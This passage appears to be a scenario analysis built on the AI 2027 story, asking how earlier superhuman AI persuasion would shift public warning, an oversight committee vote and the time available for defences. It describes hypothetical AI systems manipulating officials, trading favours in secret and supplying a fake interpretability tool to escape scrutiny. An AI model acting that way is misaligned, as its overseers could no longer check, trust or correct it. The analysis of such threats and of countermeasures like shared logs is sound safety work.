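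In the variation, the public would get earlier warning of superhuman persuasion. People could talk to a superhuman persuader in July, whereas in the original story they first hear about Agent-4's persuasion abilities from a newspaper in October. The outside evaluators who get Agent-3-mini a week before its release could also test it for persuasion as well as bioweapons.

People might not notice, though, since even a superhuman persuader can fail to change most people's minds. In the scenario's December, people ignore warnings about Agent-5 because earlier warnings about AI bioweapons, massive disinformation and stock market crashes didn't come true. A scandal over Agent-3-mini in the summer could make the new warnings more credible. Without a scandal, superhuman persuasion would look like another false alarm, and people would be even less likely to believe Agent-5's critics.

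**The October vote.** The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, so the difference between them comes down to two members. In the slowdown ending, the majority acts because of immense public pressure and its own fears of misalignment. OpenBrain could use Agent-3-mini to reduce the pressure, but it would be starting from a very low point, with 25% of the public approving of the company and 60% disapproving. Suppose one American in ten had an open conversation with the model about OpenBrain, and that it moved them by 21 percentage points, the effect that Velez and colleagues measured for a single conversation about economic policy. Approval would rise by

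$$0.1 \times 21 \approx 2 \text{ points}$$

If disapproval fell by the same amount, OpenBrain's net approval would go from −35 to about −31, which would hardly calm the protests.

OpenBrain's opponents could use the same skill. In AI 2027, Chinese and Russian propaganda bots already help stir up the October backlash, and better persuasion would make them more effective. In the committee room, executives and worried researchers could both ask Agent-3 for help with their arguments. The evidence about Agent-4 would be just as inconclusive, but members who had spent the summer reading about manipulative chatbots might be more inclined to fear the worst. On balance, early persuasion probably makes a vote to slow down slightly more likely, though the margin is only two votes, so one very good speech could matter more than these other effects.

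**Time for defences.** The table compares the July variation with the original story. It also includes Agent-4, whose leaked evaluations may already describe superhuman persuasion. In the companion story, Agent-4 is superhumanly persuasive and talks members of the Oversight Committee out of grabbing more power.

| First superhuman persuader | Months until superintelligence | Algorithmic progress in that time, at the human pace |
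|---|---|---|
| Agent-3-mini, July 2027 | 5 | About 34 years |
| Agent-4, October 2027 | 2 | About 27 years |
| Agent-5, November 2027 | 1 | About 21 years |

The last column is based on assumed multipliers of 16 for July, 25 for August, 50 for September, 70 for October and 250 for November. The July figure is an interpolation because the scenario doesn't give one. Early arrival makes the gap five times as long in calendar time but only about 60% larger in research progress, because so much of the progress happens in the final month.

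The four extra months would help the government a lot. Without a new law, it could forbid officials from consulting the models alone, let colleagues read one another's logs, and require people to prepare some briefings without AI help. In the slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee introduces shared logs in November, so in the variation someone might think of them in August. Shared logs would make it harder for Agent-5 to trade favours in secret, because officials could see what it had promised to others.

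These measures would not expose the fake interpretability tool. Officials who had learned to distrust a charming chatbot would still have no reason to doubt a tool that passed every test, unless they had researchers who could check Agent-5's thoughts without using anything Agent-5 had built.
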